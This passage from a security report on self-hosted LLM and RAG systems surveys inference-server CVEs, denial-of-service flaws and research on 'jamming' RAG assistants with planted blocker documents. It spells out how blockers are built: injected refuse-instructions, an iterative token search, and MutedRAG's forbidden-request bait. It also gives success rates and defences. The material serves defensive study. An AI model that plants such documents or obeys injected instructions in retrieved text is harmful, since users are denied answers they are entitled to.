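Ollama's Windows version also failed to verify its updates. According to CERT Polska (2026), Poland's computer emergency team, the function that should check an update's digital signature always returned success (CVE-2026-42248). A second flaw, CVE-2026-42249, let the update server control where Ollama saved the file. An attacker who could interfere with the connection, for instance on a hotel's Wi-Fi, could put a program in the folder whose programs Windows runs at every login.

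Ollama makes the connection itself, so configuring it to accept connections only from its own machine doesn't prevent this. The risk is mainly to developers' laptops, since companies usually run shared model servers on Linux. However, a developer's laptop may hold the keys to those servers.

Hartmann wrote on May 12 that Ollama had merged a fix but hadn't released it. Iron Bank's copy of the release notes lists the same change under version 0.23.3 as "harden update flows". As with Bleeding Llama, the notes don't identify the change as a security fix.

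### llama.cpp

Many programs that run models on a company's own hardware depend on llama.cpp, which is written in C and C++. In these languages, programmers must manage memory themselves, without the protection Go normally gives. Ollama has long used parts of llama.cpp, and PenguinPulse's *Ollama v0.30.0-rc17 Shifts to llama.cpp* (2026) reports that a test release in May made Ollama run llama.cpp directly. Flaws in llama.cpp are therefore likely to matter more to Ollama's users than before.

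Cyera's *Local AI Security Fragility* describes ten vulnerabilities in llama.cpp, two of them with a severity score of 9.2. Five were still unpatched when Cyera last checked, including the two most severe. Cyera's researchers say the project closed several of their reports without a fix, so they published their own patches.

One of the flaws is a use-after-free error in a feature that unloads idle models to save expensive graphics memory. The server loads a model again when the next request comes. If a request arrives during the unloading, the server may keep using a memory address that it has just released, where it may since have stored something else. The researchers could influence what was stored there by sending requests of carefully chosen sizes, so that the server would treat their data as its own.

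Cyera calls this the foundation for taking control of the machine, but doesn't report a complete takeover of a server. It did run its own code through similar flaws in example code for mobile apps. On a server, a crash is the more certain result. To prevent the error, the server has to make new requests wait until it has finished unloading. Checking each request's form wouldn't help, since every request can be valid.

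### Templates that run code

GGUF is safer than pickle because the numbers it stores can't run as code. But a GGUF file's metadata can include a chat template, a small program that arranges a conversation in the layout that particular model expects, including its markers for where the user's turn begins and ends. Most templates use Jinja, a template language common in Python web applications.

The library llama-cpp-python, which lets Python programs use llama.cpp, placed no restrictions on the Jinja templates that come with models. These templates can reach Python's own functions unless the developer prevents it, so a model's author could hide commands in a template that would run on the computer of anyone who loaded the model (CVE-2024-34359). Testing the model's answers wouldn't reveal the attack, because the model can still answer questions normally. Version 0.2.72 fixed the vulnerability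 by running templates in a sandbox that blocks access to dangerous functions.

### vLLM

vLLM is a model server that companies often choose when many people need answers at once. In CVE-2026-22807, it could run Python code that came with a model even when the administrator hadn't set `trust_remote_code`, the flag that ChromaDB let outsiders turn on. Version 0.14.0 fixed it. An attacker would have to get the company to load a malicious model, which is harder than sending a request, but an administrator who had left the flag off would have had good reason to think that such a model couldn't run code.

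CVE-2026-22778, a flaw in vLLM, let an attacker run code on a server using only requests if the server ran a model that accepts images or video. When vLLM couldn't read an image, it returned the full error message, which included an address in the server's memory. Operating systems place programs at unpredictable addresses to make memory attacks harder, and the leaked address removed much of that protection. The attacker could then use a bug in a video-decoding library to run code. Version 0.14.1 fixed the flaw. A company whose assistant reads only text can avoid this kind of attack by serving a text-only model.

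## How can a request or a file make the service stop?

A single file that the software can't finish reading may be enough to stop a RAG system, even if the attacker can't run code on its servers or read their memory. Denial of service is the most common type of flaw that Liu and colleagues found in the packages that open models import. The code can crash, run an operation that never ends or blocks all others, use unlimited memory, fill the disk, recurse without limit, or become extremely slow on certain inputs.

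| Flaw | Input | What it uses up | Severity | Fixed version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama, CVE-2024-39720 | A model file of 4 bytes | Nothing (the process crashes) | No NVD score | 0.1.46 |
| Ollama, CVE-2024-39721 | The path of an endless system file | Processor | Not given | 0.1.34 or 0.1.46 |
| pypdf, CVE-2026-59936 | A PDF with an unfinished image | One processor core | 7.5 | 6.14.1 |
| vLLM, CVE-2025-62426 | A long text with an unexpected option | The thread that handles every request | 6.5 | 0.11.1 |
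| vLLM, CVE-2026-34756 | A request for millions of answers | Memory | No NVD score | 0.19.0 |
| ChromaDB, CVE-2026-85664 | Huge index settings | Memory | 8.7 (v4) | None |
| vLLM, CVE-2026-54233 | A compressed audio file | Memory | 6.5 | 0.23.1rc0 |
| vLLM, CVE-2025-29770 | Many short requests, each with a new answer format | Disk | 6.5 | 0.8.0 |
| LlamaIndex, CVE-2025-5302 | Deeply nested JSON | Python's recursion limit | 8.6 | 0.12.38 |
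| vLLM, CVE-2025-48887 | Text that a search pattern handles badly | Processor | 6.5 | 0.9.0 |

The score marked v4 uses the newer version of CVSS, which rates these flaws higher. For example, *CVE-2026-59936* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE), lists the pypdf flaw at 7.5 under the older version and 8.7 under the newer one.

### Crashes and stop commands

A client can create a model in Ollama by uploading a GGUF file and then sending a second request to build the model from it. Oligo found that a 4-byte file, just long enough to hold the marker that identifies the format, crashed the server. Ollama read past the end of the data, and the operating system stopped the process because it tried to read memory it wasn't allowed to access. NVD's *CVE-2024-39720* (2024) classes this as an out-of-bounds read, the same kind of mistake as Bleeding Llama. The server can prevent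 the crash by checking that the file is long enough to contain a header.

An administrator can set a server to restart automatically, but the attacker can send the two requests again. In ingestion, a single upload can cause repeated crashes. To avoid losing documents, queues often give a document to another worker if the first one crashes. If the document caused the crash, it will crash the next worker too. The queue should therefore set a document aside after two or three failures.

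Some crashes need a sequence of requests. vLLM can use speculative decoding, which saves time by guessing the next few tokens with little compute and having the model accept or reject them. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-54234*, a crafted series of generation and cancellation requests could make this step produce a token that isn't in the model's vocabulary. That crashed the process running the model, and all clients lost the service until someone restarted it. The requests go through an optional interface called gRPC. vLLM's security guide, *Security*, states that this interface is off by default and has no login.

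In other cases, an attacker can shut down the server with a request. OSV's *CVE-2026-69111* (2026) describes a management request in Milvus that lets an attacker shut down a chosen component, such as the proxy that receives queries, without logging in. The vulnerability scores 8.7 under the newer scoring system. The entry's description lists version 2.6.22 as vulnerable, but its version data lists the same version as the fix. Either way, a company running that version should block outside access to the management port.

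vLLM has similar commands. An administrator can require an API key, but vLLM warns that the key protects only some of the server's addresses. Anyone who can reach the server can pause it or cancel the requests it is working on, with no key at all. The guide recommends a reverse proxy that passes on only the addresses users need.

### Operations that never finish

Ollama's create command accepted the path of a file with build instructions and read that file to the end. On Unix systems, some devices appear as files, including one that supplies endless random data. When Oligo gave the command the path of that device, the server kept reading even after the client had disconnected. Several such calls raised processor use to 80–90 percent.

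A limit on open connections wouldn't stop this attack, because the attacker has already disconnected. The server should accept only ordinary files, stop reading after a fixed number of bytes and cancel the task when the client disconnects. Oligo lists versions before 0.1.34 as vulnerable in its entry for the flaw, but reports in its timeline that Ollama fixed the denial-of-service flaws in 0.1.46. Version 0.1.34 was already out when Oligo reported the flaw, so 0.1.46 is the safer minimum.

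PDF libraries have had many bugs that cause endless loops. A PDF page can contain a small image directly among its drawing instructions, with a marker where the image ends. Before version 6.14.1, pypdf could search forever if this marker was missing, for example while extracting the page's text. *CVE-2026-59935*, an entry from the software security company Checkmarx, describes the same problem in images that use either of two text encodings, which remained until version 6.14.2.

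pypdf's developers had already repaired three other loops in 2026:

- Version 6.6.2 fixed a loop in reading bookmarks, according to OSV's *GHSA-2q4j-m29v-hq73* (2026).
- Version 6.7.2 fixed one in the tables that record where each part of a PDF is. A table can point to an earlier table, and OSV's *GHSA-2rw7-x74f-jg35* (2026) explains that an attacker could arrange these pointers in a circle.
- Version 6.9.2 fixed one in the code that tries to recover from malformed data, which OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3012* (2026) says runs only in pypdf's non-strict mode.

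Cybersecurity Help's *Excessive Iteration in PyPDF* (2026) reports a related flaw in which a large size value in a PDF could make the library repeat a step far too many times before the loop ended.

PDFs contain many pointers from one part to another, and code that follows them has to detect when it has returned to a part it has already visited to avoid looping. Turning off error recovery would remove one source of loops. But many legitimate PDFs are slightly malformed, so a company that did this would probably lose documents it needs.

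A stuck parser can be hard to notice. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3008* (2026), an older pypdf loop blocks the current process and can keep one processor core fully busy, but doesn't affect memory. An alarm for high memory use therefore won't go off, and a check that only confirms the process exists will pass. The most general protection is to parse each file in a separate process and kill that process if it exceeds a time limit, which also works on loops that nobody has discovered yet.

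An operation can block other requests even if it eventually finishes. vLLM's web server uses an event loop, a single thread that switches between requests when one is waiting. If one request starts a long calculation that never pauses, all the others have to wait. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2012* (2026) describes how a user with an account could cause this. vLLM passed the user's chat template options to a function without checking their names. One option turned on tokenization, the splitting of text into tokens, at a point where the developers hadn't expected it. A long enough text then blocked the event loop.

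As in ChromaToast, a client could set an option that the server should have controlled. OSV suggests hard-coding the option's value or checking the user's options against the template before using them. A related flaw let clients supply the template itself. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2013* (2026), a hostile template could use so much processor time or memory that the server stopped responding. A sandbox that only blocks dangerous functions wouldn't prevent this, because a template can do it with just a long loop.

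### Memory

vLLM lets a client ask for several alternative answers to one prompt, with a parameter called n. NVD's *CVE-2026-34756* (2026) explains that versions before 0.19.0 had no upper limit on n. The server copied the request once for each answer before putting it in the queue, so a single request could create millions of copies, block the event loop and use up the memory. A limit on how much the model generates at once would have come too late, because the damage happened before the request reached the queue.

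vLLM now rejects any n above 16,384 by default, and its guide suggests 64 or 128 for public servers. The difference is large. If each answer has 500 tokens, one request at the default limit produces about 8.2 million tokens, while one at 64 produces 32,000. Zyz3366 (2026), in *Soumettre #814645*, a report to the vulnerability database VulDB, found that permitted values could still deny service to other users of a shared server in version 0.19.0. OSV's *CVE-2026-9540* (2026) gives that problem 5.5 under the newer scoring system and says that a fix was awaiting acceptance. A cap that prevents a crash may therefore be far too high to keep the service fast for everyone.

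ChromaDB does not cap three settings of its search index, so an anonymous client can exhaust the server's memory by setting them to huge values. The index, known as HNSW, links each embedding to some of its neighbours, and a search follows these links instead of comparing the question with every chunk. More links can make the search more accurate but take more memory. OSV's *CVE-2026-85664* (2026) reports that the memory runs out during compaction, when the server updates the index. The crash can therefore come some time after the request that caused it, which makes the cause harder to find in the logs. OSV lists versions up to 1.5.9 as affected and names no fixed release. Until there is one, a company can block large values with a proxy in front of ChromaDB.

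A server also has to check the size of an upload before loading it all into memory. vLLM's documented limit for uploaded audio is 25 MB, but INCIBE's *CVE-2026-55646* explains that versions 0.22.0 to 0.23.0 read the whole file into memory before comparing its size with the limit, so an oversized file took up memory before the server rejected it. Version 0.24.0 fixed this. The header, which is the part of a request that describes its contents, also needs a limit. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2021* (2026) reports that one request with an extremely large header could exhaust vLLM's memory without a login.

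### Small files that expand

Checking the size of an upload isn't enough if the file is compressed. OSV's *CVE-2026-54233* (2026) describes a 25 MB audio file that takes up about 14.9 GB when vLLM decodes it, roughly 600 times as much. If a company transcribes recorded meetings for its knowledge base, anyone who can supply a recording can supply a file like this.

The repair is to limit the decoded size as well. vLLM now allows at most 600 seconds of decoded audio and, separately, 256 MiB of decoded data. The second limit is necessary because an attacker can lie about the file's sample rate, the number of measurements per second:

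duration = number of samples / sample rate

Ten hours of sound at 16,000 samples per second contain 576 million samples. If the sample rate is listed in the file as 960,000, the formula gives exactly 600 seconds, and the duration limit allows the file. At 4 bytes per sample, the audio would still need 2.3 GB, which exceeds the byte limit.

vLLM applies the same precaution to embeddings that a client sends ready-made. The client can send them as a sparse array, which lists only the nonzero values and states the full dimensions separately. According to the guide, a few hundred bytes in this format can expand to hundreds of gigabytes, so vLLM calculates the full size first and rejects anything above 2 GiB.

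Developers have to add such limits on every route to the decoder. The flaw with the 25 MB file was in the transcription interface. In September 2026, vuln.today's *CVE-2025-48887*, a page from an automated tracker that also lists other vLLM flaws, listed a new case in which a small compressed audio file sent through vLLM's chat interface exhausted the memory.

Plain text can expand too, because one XML entity can contain several others. If each of nine entities refers ten times to the one before, a file shorter than a page expands to a billion copies of the original text. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1519* (2026) lists an older flaw of this type in the LangChain component that reads XML written by a language model. The flaw mainly affects applications that offer this component over the web, where an attacker may get the model to write the harmful XML. The parser can avoid the problem by rejecting entity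 definitions, which also stops the XXE attacks on document loaders.

### A full disk

Ollama's pull command downloads a model. Oligo pointed out that an attacker can repeat the command until the disk is full, because the server requires no login. Models take up several gigabytes each, so this may not take many requests. Ollama's maintainers disputed that this was a vulnerability and recommended that companies filter which commands users can reach. Oligo replied that many people install Ollama without knowing they need to do this.

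vLLM had a disk problem that was less obvious. A client can ask for an answer in a particular structure, described by a schema, and vLLM used a library called Outlines that prepares a set of rules for each new schema. The library saved these rules on disk to avoid repeating the work. OSV's *CVE-2025-29770* (2025) explains that a user could send a stream of very short requests, each with a different schema, and so add a file to the disk each time. Choosing another library in the server's settings didn't help, because the client could select Outlines for a single request.

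Restarting the service frees memory but doesn't clear a full disk. If the vector store is on that disk, it can't save new chunks, even though nobody attacked the store itself. Separate partitions for models, caches and the vector store prevent one from filling the space the others need. A cache also needs a maximum size, so that the program deletes old entries to make room for new ones.

### Nested data and circular links

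Programmers often handle nested data with recursion, where a function calls itself for each level. Python normally stops a program that goes about 1,000 calls deep. LlamaIndex's JSONReader, which loads JSON files, had no depth limit of its own. NVD's *CVE-2025-5302* (2025) describes how a deeply nested file could make JSONReader hit Python's limit and possibly crash. A file of only a few kilobytes can hold that many levels.

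Python reports the problem as an error that a program can catch, so an ingestion program that handles errors separately for each file can skip the bad file and continue. A program that processes a whole batch without such handling will lose the batch.

Web loaders can get stuck in a loop for the same reason. LlamaIndex's KnowledgeBaseWebReader collects articles from a help site by following links. According to Corgea's *LlamaIndex Uncontrolled Resource Consumption vulnerability*, an address that led back to the site's starting page could make it call itself endlessly. INCIBE's later report, *CVE-2025-1752* (2025), found that the function had a maximum depth setting but didn't apply it properly. OSV's *GHSA-7c85-87cp-mr6g* (2025) describes the same flaw, which version 0.12.21 fixed. LangChain's SitemapLoader had failed similarly when a sitemap, a website's list of its own pages, listed itself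 (NVD's *CVE-2024-2965*).

A depth limit stops all of these, but a crawler should also keep a list of the pages it has visited. Otherwise it can revisit the same few pages many times before it reaches the limit.

### Patterns that take exponential time

Some regular expressions (text-matching rules) can match the same text in many ways. Suppose a pattern looks for one or more groups, each made of one or more letters "a", followed by a full stop. If the text is a row of n letters with no full stop, many programs try every way of dividing the letters into groups before they give up:

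number of divisions = 2^(n − 1)

At 10 million attempts per second, 30 letters take about 54 seconds and 40 letters take more than 15 hours. Limiting the length of the text doesn't help much when 40 characters can cause a delay that long.

INCIBE's *CVE-2025-48887* (2025) describes a pattern with this kind of nested repetition in the vLLM code that detects a model's tool calls. OSV's *CVE-2025-48887* (2025) scores it 6.5. OSV's *CVE-2025-71379* (2026) lists patterns with the same fault in several other parts of vLLM before version 0.9.0 and scores them 5.3 under the newer system. Developers can rewrite such a pattern so that it matches each text in only one way, or use a search library whose running time grows in proportion to the length of the text.

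### Severity scores for denial of service

Under the older version of CVSS, a remote flaw that only stops a service typically scores 7.5, or 6.5 if the attacker needs an account. A team that patches only critical flaws, which start at 9.0, will leave nearly all of these flaws unpatched.

The scores also depend on assumptions that may not fit a RAG system. OSV scores the circular-pointer flaw in pypdf at 1.2 under the newer system, but *CVE-2026-27628* (2026), from TuxCare, a company that sells security patches, scores the same flaw at 7.5 under the older one. The change of system explains little of that gap. OSV assumes that a person has to take part in the attack and that the service suffers only slightly, while TuxCare assumes that the attack needs no one's help and seriously disrupts the service. TuxCare's assumptions better fit a pipeline that opens every attachment automatically.

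OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2561* (2026) gives LangChain's sitemap flaw a severity score of only 4.2, which partly reflects an assumption that the attacker needs physical access to the machine. That makes little sense for a program that reads sitemaps from the web. By contrast, OSV's *GHSA-7753-xrfw-ch36* (2025) scores the nested JSON flaw too high, at 8.6, because it counts some loss of confidentiality and integrity, although the description mentions only resource use and crashes. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-5472* (2025) gives 6.5 to what appears to be the same flaw, with the same fixed version.

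### How few uploads it takes

Suppose a company has 8 workers that parse documents, and an attacker has a PDF that takes 600 seconds to parse. The attacker can keep every worker busy with one upload per interval of this length:

interval = parsing time / number of workers = 600 s / 8 = 75 s

That is 48 uploads an hour. If the company allows each user 10 uploads a minute, the attacker uses only 8 percent of the allowance. If the files never finish processing, 8 uploads in total are enough.

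At 48 uploads an hour, the attacker's files take up all of the workers' time, which is 8 × 3,600 = 28,800 seconds per hour. Ordinary documents still get processed at first, but they wait longer. If employees add 500 of them an hour and each takes 2 seconds, the queue grows by 1,000 seconds of work per hour, so the delay grows by about two minutes every hour. If the attacker doubles the rate, which takes only one upload every 37.5 seconds, the delay grows by about an hour every hour.

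A time limit for each file changes these numbers.

| Most time a file can take | Uploads per hour that occupy 8 workers | Within a limit of 600 per hour? |
|---|---|---|
| 600 seconds | 48 | Yes |
| 120 seconds | 240 | Yes |
| 30 seconds | 960 | No |

Neither limit works well alone, because the upload limit allows a few files that take a long time to process, and the time limit allows many files that each finish just within it. Together, limits of 30 seconds per file and 600 uploads an hour prevent one account from occupying all the workers, though an attacker with two accounts could still do it.

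A better approach is to limit the amount of work. The company could give each outside sender 600 seconds of parsing time per hour, about 2 percent of the total, whether for one file or 300. An attacker would then need 48 accounts to use all the parsing time. For a request to a model server, the equivalent measure is the number of answers multiplied by their maximum length, which the server can calculate before it starts. The time needed to parse a PDF is harder to predict from its size, so the software has to measure the time as it runs and stop when the sender reaches the limit.

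Strict time limits also reject some legitimate documents, such as an 800-page scanned manual. The company can send these to a separate queue with its own one or two workers, so that slow files delay only each other.

### When ingestion stops but answers continue

Employees notice within minutes if the model server crashes. Stalled ingestion is harder to notice because the assistant keeps answering from the documents indexed before the stall. The vector store and the model server don't need the parsers to handle a question.

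Suppose the workers get stuck on a Friday evening, and on Monday the company shortens the period for refund claims from 60 days to 30. The new policy stays in the queue, so an employee who asks about refunds gets the old rule, perhaps with a correct reference to the old document, and no sign that a newer one exists.

Deletions can wait in the same queue. If the company withdraws a document because it contains an error or someone's private data, the assistant may keep quoting it until the queue moves again. An attacker who has planted a false document could use a stalled queue to keep it in the index longer.

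The usual health checks miss this because they test whether the assistant responds. A more useful check measures the age of the oldest document in the queue and raises an alarm when it passes, say, an hour. The company can also put its own policies in a separate queue from files that outsiders send, so that a customer's PDF can't delay a change to the refund rules.

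## How can a stored document block or slow down answers?

A stored document can block or slow down answers even when every program in the pipeline works as designed and logs no errors. The parser reads the document correctly, the vector store returns it because it resembles the question, and the model then refuses to answer or uses far more computation than usual.

In *Machine Against the RAG*, Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024) named the refusal attack jamming and the planted text a blocker document. Suppose a hostile customer plants a blocker document to target the question about refund deadlines. When an employee asks that question, the vector store returns the blocker along with four passages from the real policy, and the assistant replies that it doesn't have enough information.

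A refusal is less suspicious than a wrong answer because models often refuse for legitimate reasons and a refusal contains no claim to fact-check. Shafran and colleagues suggest that a business owner might use jamming to keep bad reviews out of AI-generated summaries, or an employee might use it to hide customer complaints.

### Making a blocker document

The attacker in this scenario can add one document and edit it repeatedly, but can't change or delete any others. The attacker can also ask the system questions and see its replies, but doesn't know which models it uses or how many chunks it retrieves. Shafran and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the exact wording of the question to block. That is realistic if a company fills in standard questionnaires or builds fixed questions into its software, but less so if employees write their own questions.

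A blocker has two parts, a copy of the question, which gets the document retrieved, and text that causes the refusal. This design follows PoisonedRAG, an earlier attack that plants several texts per question to make a system give a false answer the attacker has chosen.

Shafran and colleagues compared three ways to write the second part. The simplest is an instruction to ignore the other passages and refuse, which is a form of indirect prompt injection. Another is to have GPT-4 write a short passage that would lead to a refusal, usually by claiming that the details are unavailable. The third is a search by trial and error:

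1. Start with 50 placeholder tokens.
2. Pick one position at random and make 32 versions of the text, each with a different token there.
3. Put each version in the knowledge base in turn, ask the question and record the reply.
4. Keep the version whose reply is most similar to a typical refusal, or the old text if none is better.
5. Repeat until the system says "I don't know", 100 rounds pass without a change, or the search reaches 1,000 rounds.

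With the notation from the retrieval formula, step 4 keeps the version b that has the highest value of

sim(E(reply to b), E(typical refusal))

The attacker can use any embedding model for this comparison. The resulting text is mostly gibberish and contains no instruction, so a defence that looks for instructions will not detect it.

### Success rates in 2024

Shafran and colleagues tested blockers on 100 questions from each of two datasets: Natural Questions, with 2.6 million Wikipedia documents, and MS-MARCO, with 8.8 million web documents. They used two embedding models, GTR-base and Contriever, and retrieved five documents per question. The system retrieved more than 97 percent of the blockers for their target questions and none for the other test questions.

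A question counted as jammed if the system answered it before the attack but not afterwards. GPT-4 classified the replies, and its classifications matched a human's in more than 90 percent of the cases checked. The table gives the rates for Natural Questions with Contriever, where the attacker tried to make the system reply that it lacked information.

| Model | Instruction | Passage by GPT-4 | Search |
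|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 87% | 47% | 61% |
| Llama-2 13B | 87% | 47% | 60% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 73% | 53% | 67% |
| Vicuna 7B | 77% | 28% | 45% |
| Vicuna 13B | 86% | 20% | 50% |
| Mistral 7B | 82% | 29% | 34% |

Instructions worked best here, but much less well when the attacker wanted the model to refuse on grounds of safety or accuracy. On Mistral, for example, their success rate fell from 82 percent to 21 and 23 percent, while the search's stayed between 34 and 45 percent. Across all models, datasets and types of refusal, the search jammed between 28 and 73 percent of questions.

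How well the passages blocked answers depended heavily on which model wrote them. GPT-4 sometimes declined to write them. When the researchers used Claude 3 Opus instead, the success rate fell by half on average. For one question about a film, Claude wrote a true description of the film, which did not block the answer.

A blocker also takes the place of a genuine document, which might cause refusals by itself. To check this, the researchers retrieved only the four remaining genuine documents. The system then refused at most 10 percent of the questions it had answered with five genuine documents. On Llama-2 7B, however, a blocker with only placeholder tokens after the question jammed 22 percent, so the search accounts for only part of that model's jamming rate.

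These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the rates are now mainly of historical interest. Even then, blockers made for the small models rarely worked on larger ones, jamming 0 to 13 percent of questions on eight larger models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Running the search directly against three of the larger systems worked better, jamming 3 of 10 questions on GPT-4o mini, 1 of 10 on GPT-4o and 3 of 10 on Gemini 1.5 Flash, but ten questions are too few to give a reliable rate.

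In a comparison of only three small models, those with higher scores on DecodingTrust, a benchmark of trustworthiness, tended to be easier to jam. Llama-2 7B had the highest overall score and was the easiest to jam. Shafran and colleagues suggest that models score well on such benchmarks partly by refusing to answer, which is the behaviour a blocker exploits. However, rankings from other safety benchmarks had no consistent relationship with jamming resistance.

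### The cost of the search

The search can take up to 32,000 queries for a single question (1,000 rounds of 32 queries), but it stopped after 160 rounds on average, or about 5,000 queries. The search took around 20 minutes for the smaller models on the researchers' own machines, where each new version of the document took effect at once.

An outsider would probably need much longer, because every version has to pass through ingestion before the attacker can test it. If a company re-indexes its sources once an hour, testing 5,120 versions would take 213 days. The company could notice thousands of identical questions from one account. The attacker could instead run the search on a private copy of the system, but blockers rarely transferred between models, and Shafran and colleagues left open whether a blocker would work with a different set of documents.

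An attacker who can email a company but can't question its internal assistant can't run the search against it, because the search needs feedback from the assistant. An instruction or a passage written by another model needs no such feedback, so these are the more likely threats to an internal system.

### Defences against the 2024 blockers

Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a language model. For a text of n tokens x₁ to xₙ, it is

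perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log p(xᵢ | the tokens before xᵢ))

A text has a perplexity of 16 if the model gives every token in it a probability of 1/16. In Shafran and colleagues' test, genuine documents had an average perplexity of about 16 and blockers made by the search averaged about 291, so a perplexity filter could separate them almost completely. It wouldn't catch the other two kinds of blocker, which consist of ordinary sentences.

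Rewording the question also worked well as a defense. GPT-4 wrote five paraphrases of each question, and the share of questions jammed fell to between 2 and 16 percent. The system still retrieved most of the blocker documents, so rewording probably worked mainly because the search had tuned them to one exact wording.

Paraphrasing questions causes problems even without an attack. Depending on the model, it made the system stop answering in 5 to 14 percent of cases, and in 6 to 10 percent it made the system answer a question it had refused in the original wording. It can also change a question's meaning. When GPT-4 translated a question about the festival of Holi into Hindi, Llama-2 explained Passover. Paraphrasing the stored documents instead cut jamming to below 10 percent, but letting a model rewrite all of a company's contracts is impractical.

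Retrieving more documents makes a blocker document less effective. With ten documents instead of five, the blocking rate fell from 66 to 51 percent on Llama-2 7B and from 39 to 26 percent on Vicuna 7B. However, the longer prompts cost more and sometimes exceeded these models' limits.

Shafran and colleagues also tested two training methods that teach a model to ignore instructions in retrieved data. On Mistral, with 20 questions, StruQ cut the success rate of planted instructions from 70 to 20 percent, but the success rate of search-based attacks rose from 35 to 50 percent. SecAlign, which also trains the model away from undesired responses, cut these rates to 0 and 5 percent, respectively. A model trained this way may also ignore some legitimate instructions, so a company would need to check that it still answers ordinary questions well.

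### Provoking a safety refusal

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, such as a question about how to build a bomb. *Hoist with His Own Petard* (Suo, Shang and colleagues, 2025) describes MutedRAG, an attack that uses these refusals to block a system's answers. The attacker plants a text that contains the target question, a forbidden request and wording that directs the model's attention to that request. The model then refuses to answer, although the user's question was harmless.

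The attacker doesn't need to query the system or tune the text to its model. On HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that combine facts from several articles, one planted text per question blocked answers to 79 percent of questions on GPT-4 and 95 percent on GPT-3.5. PoisonedRAG, adapted to cause refusals, blocked 1.6 percent on GPT-4 and 23 percent on GPT-3.5 with the same number of texts.

The results were weaker on the other two datasets, where MutedRAG blocked about 25 percent of questions on GPT-4. The HotpotQA system may have been unusually easy to push into refusing, since it refused 43 percent of that dataset's questions before the attack. Suo and colleagues left those questions out.

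An attacker who knows the embedding model can make one text cover several similar questions. On HotpotQA, 785 texts blocked about 3,900 questions on GPT-3.5, or about five per text. On the other datasets, each text covered only about one question, probably because the questions had less in common.

Some defences that worked on the 2024 blockers failed here. Paraphrasing the questions raised the attack's success rate from 95 to 97 percent, because a model refuses a forbidden request however the employee words the harmless question. Retrieving more documents also raised it. Removing exact duplicates had no effect because each planted text began with a different question. A filter for near-duplicates might do better, since the endings followed a fixed pattern. Checking perplexity exposed most of the planted texts, because the question and the forbidden request fit together badly, but Suo and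 colleagues expect that an attacker could make the two fit better.

### The 2025 benchmark

Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) tested 13 attacks and 7 defences under the same conditions, mostly with GPT-4o mini, in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. On Natural Questions, blockers containing instructions succeeded for 85 percent of questions, passages written by another model for 87 percent, and blockers made by the search for 59 percent.

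These rates are far above those that Shafran and colleagues found for larger models, but the tests differ. The benchmark's retrieval scores imply that it planted several texts per question. The score in question, F1, combines the share of retrieved texts that are planted with the share of planted texts that the system retrieves. With one planted text among five results, F1 is at most

F1 = 2 × 0.2 × 1 / (0.2 + 1) ≈ 0.33

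The benchmark reports values between 0.75 and 0.83 for the three jamming methods, so the planted texts must have filled most of the prompt. That is a much easier attack than one in which a single planted text has to outweigh four genuine documents.

Jamming nearly disappeared when the researchers added more correct texts to the knowledge base. No jamming method succeeded for more than 13 percent of questions on the expanded versions of five datasets, and most stayed below 5 percent. The F1 scores fell too, so the correct texts mainly pushed the planted ones out of the results.

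A company gets this protection only for subjects that many of its documents cover. It may have dozens of pages on its refund policy but only one record of a particular customer's complaint, so a document planted to hide that complaint would have little competition. Adding copies of the record might help keep a blocker out, but each copy would have to be correct and up to date.

The table shows how often jamming succeeded on Natural Questions with each defence.

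| Defence | Instruction | Passage by another model | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 87% | 59% |
| Perplexity filter | 85% | 88% | 63% |
| Paraphrasing | 88% | 97% | 55% |
| RobustRAG | 53% | 11% | 11% |
| InstructRAG | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| AstuteRAG | 8% | 1% | 0% |
| TrustRAG | 1% | 1% | 0% |

RobustRAG has the model process the passages separately and combines the results. InstructRAG has it explain how the passages lead to an answer. AstuteRAG compares the passages with information the model learned in training, and TrustRAG filters out suspicious passages before making a similar comparison. With any of the last three, the system still answered 73 to 82 percent of the questions correctly under attack.

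Those results may not carry over to private documents. GPT-4o mini learned many of the facts on Wikipedia in training, so AstuteRAG and TrustRAG can use that knowledge when a passage looks wrong. Its training didn't cover a company's refund policy or last week's support tickets. InstructRAG depends less on such knowledge, so it is probably the better one for a company to test first.

The perplexity filter's failure contradicts the 2024 result, at least for blockers made by the search. The two teams may have set the filter's threshold differently. A strict threshold catches more gibberish but also removes legitimate documents with high perplexity, such as part lists and tables.

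Some attacks in the benchmark are meant to block every question that contains a chosen word, such as a company's name. One of them, AgentPoison, blocked at least 99 percent of such questions on four of the five original datasets and none on the fifth. It requires the attacker to know the embedding model and the contents of the knowledge base. Another, Phantom, failed on all five datasets, although its designers had reported success.

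Blocking was also harder in multi-turn conversations. The benchmark's system rewrote each question to reflect earlier messages, so the new wording often no longer matched the planted text.

### Vague answers and newer models

A company can look for jamming by counting refusals, but a model can also fail to help without refusing. In *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) call this a soft failure. Asked about the origin of the song "Hotel California", their test system discussed the song at length but cited invented disagreements between sources and never answered.

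The DEJA attack uses one language model to write and revise the planted passage and another to score how useful the system's replies are, based on whether they solve the problem, how specific they are and how much new information they contain. The attack keeps passages that produce soft failures, which are replies that score low but are not outright refusals. It caused soft failures on more than 79 percent of the attacked questions and refusals on fewer than 15 percent.

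DEJA's passages read naturally, so they passed perplexity filters. They also worked on paraphrased questions. Employees would probably conclude that the knowledge base was incomplete. A company could have a model score a sample of its real answers in the same way and investigate subjects where the scores suddenly drop.

The passages still begin with the target question, as the 2024 blockers do. *CamoDocs* (2026) notes that simply checking whether stored texts contain the user's question can catch such attacks. That check would also flag a company's own FAQ pages, so it works best on documents from outsiders. *CamoDocs* also presents an attack that avoids copying the question, but that attack is meant to cause wrong answers.

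None of these jamming tests used a model released in 2026. The nearest evidence is *Semantic Chameleon* (2026), which tested 15 scenarios in which attackers planted documents to change a model's output. The attacks succeeded in 47 percent of scenarios on GPT-5.3, 60 percent on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 93 percent on Llama 4. Newer models therefore still act on planted text, but 15 scenarios is a small sample, and an attack that makes a model accept a false claim won't necessarily make it refuse a question.

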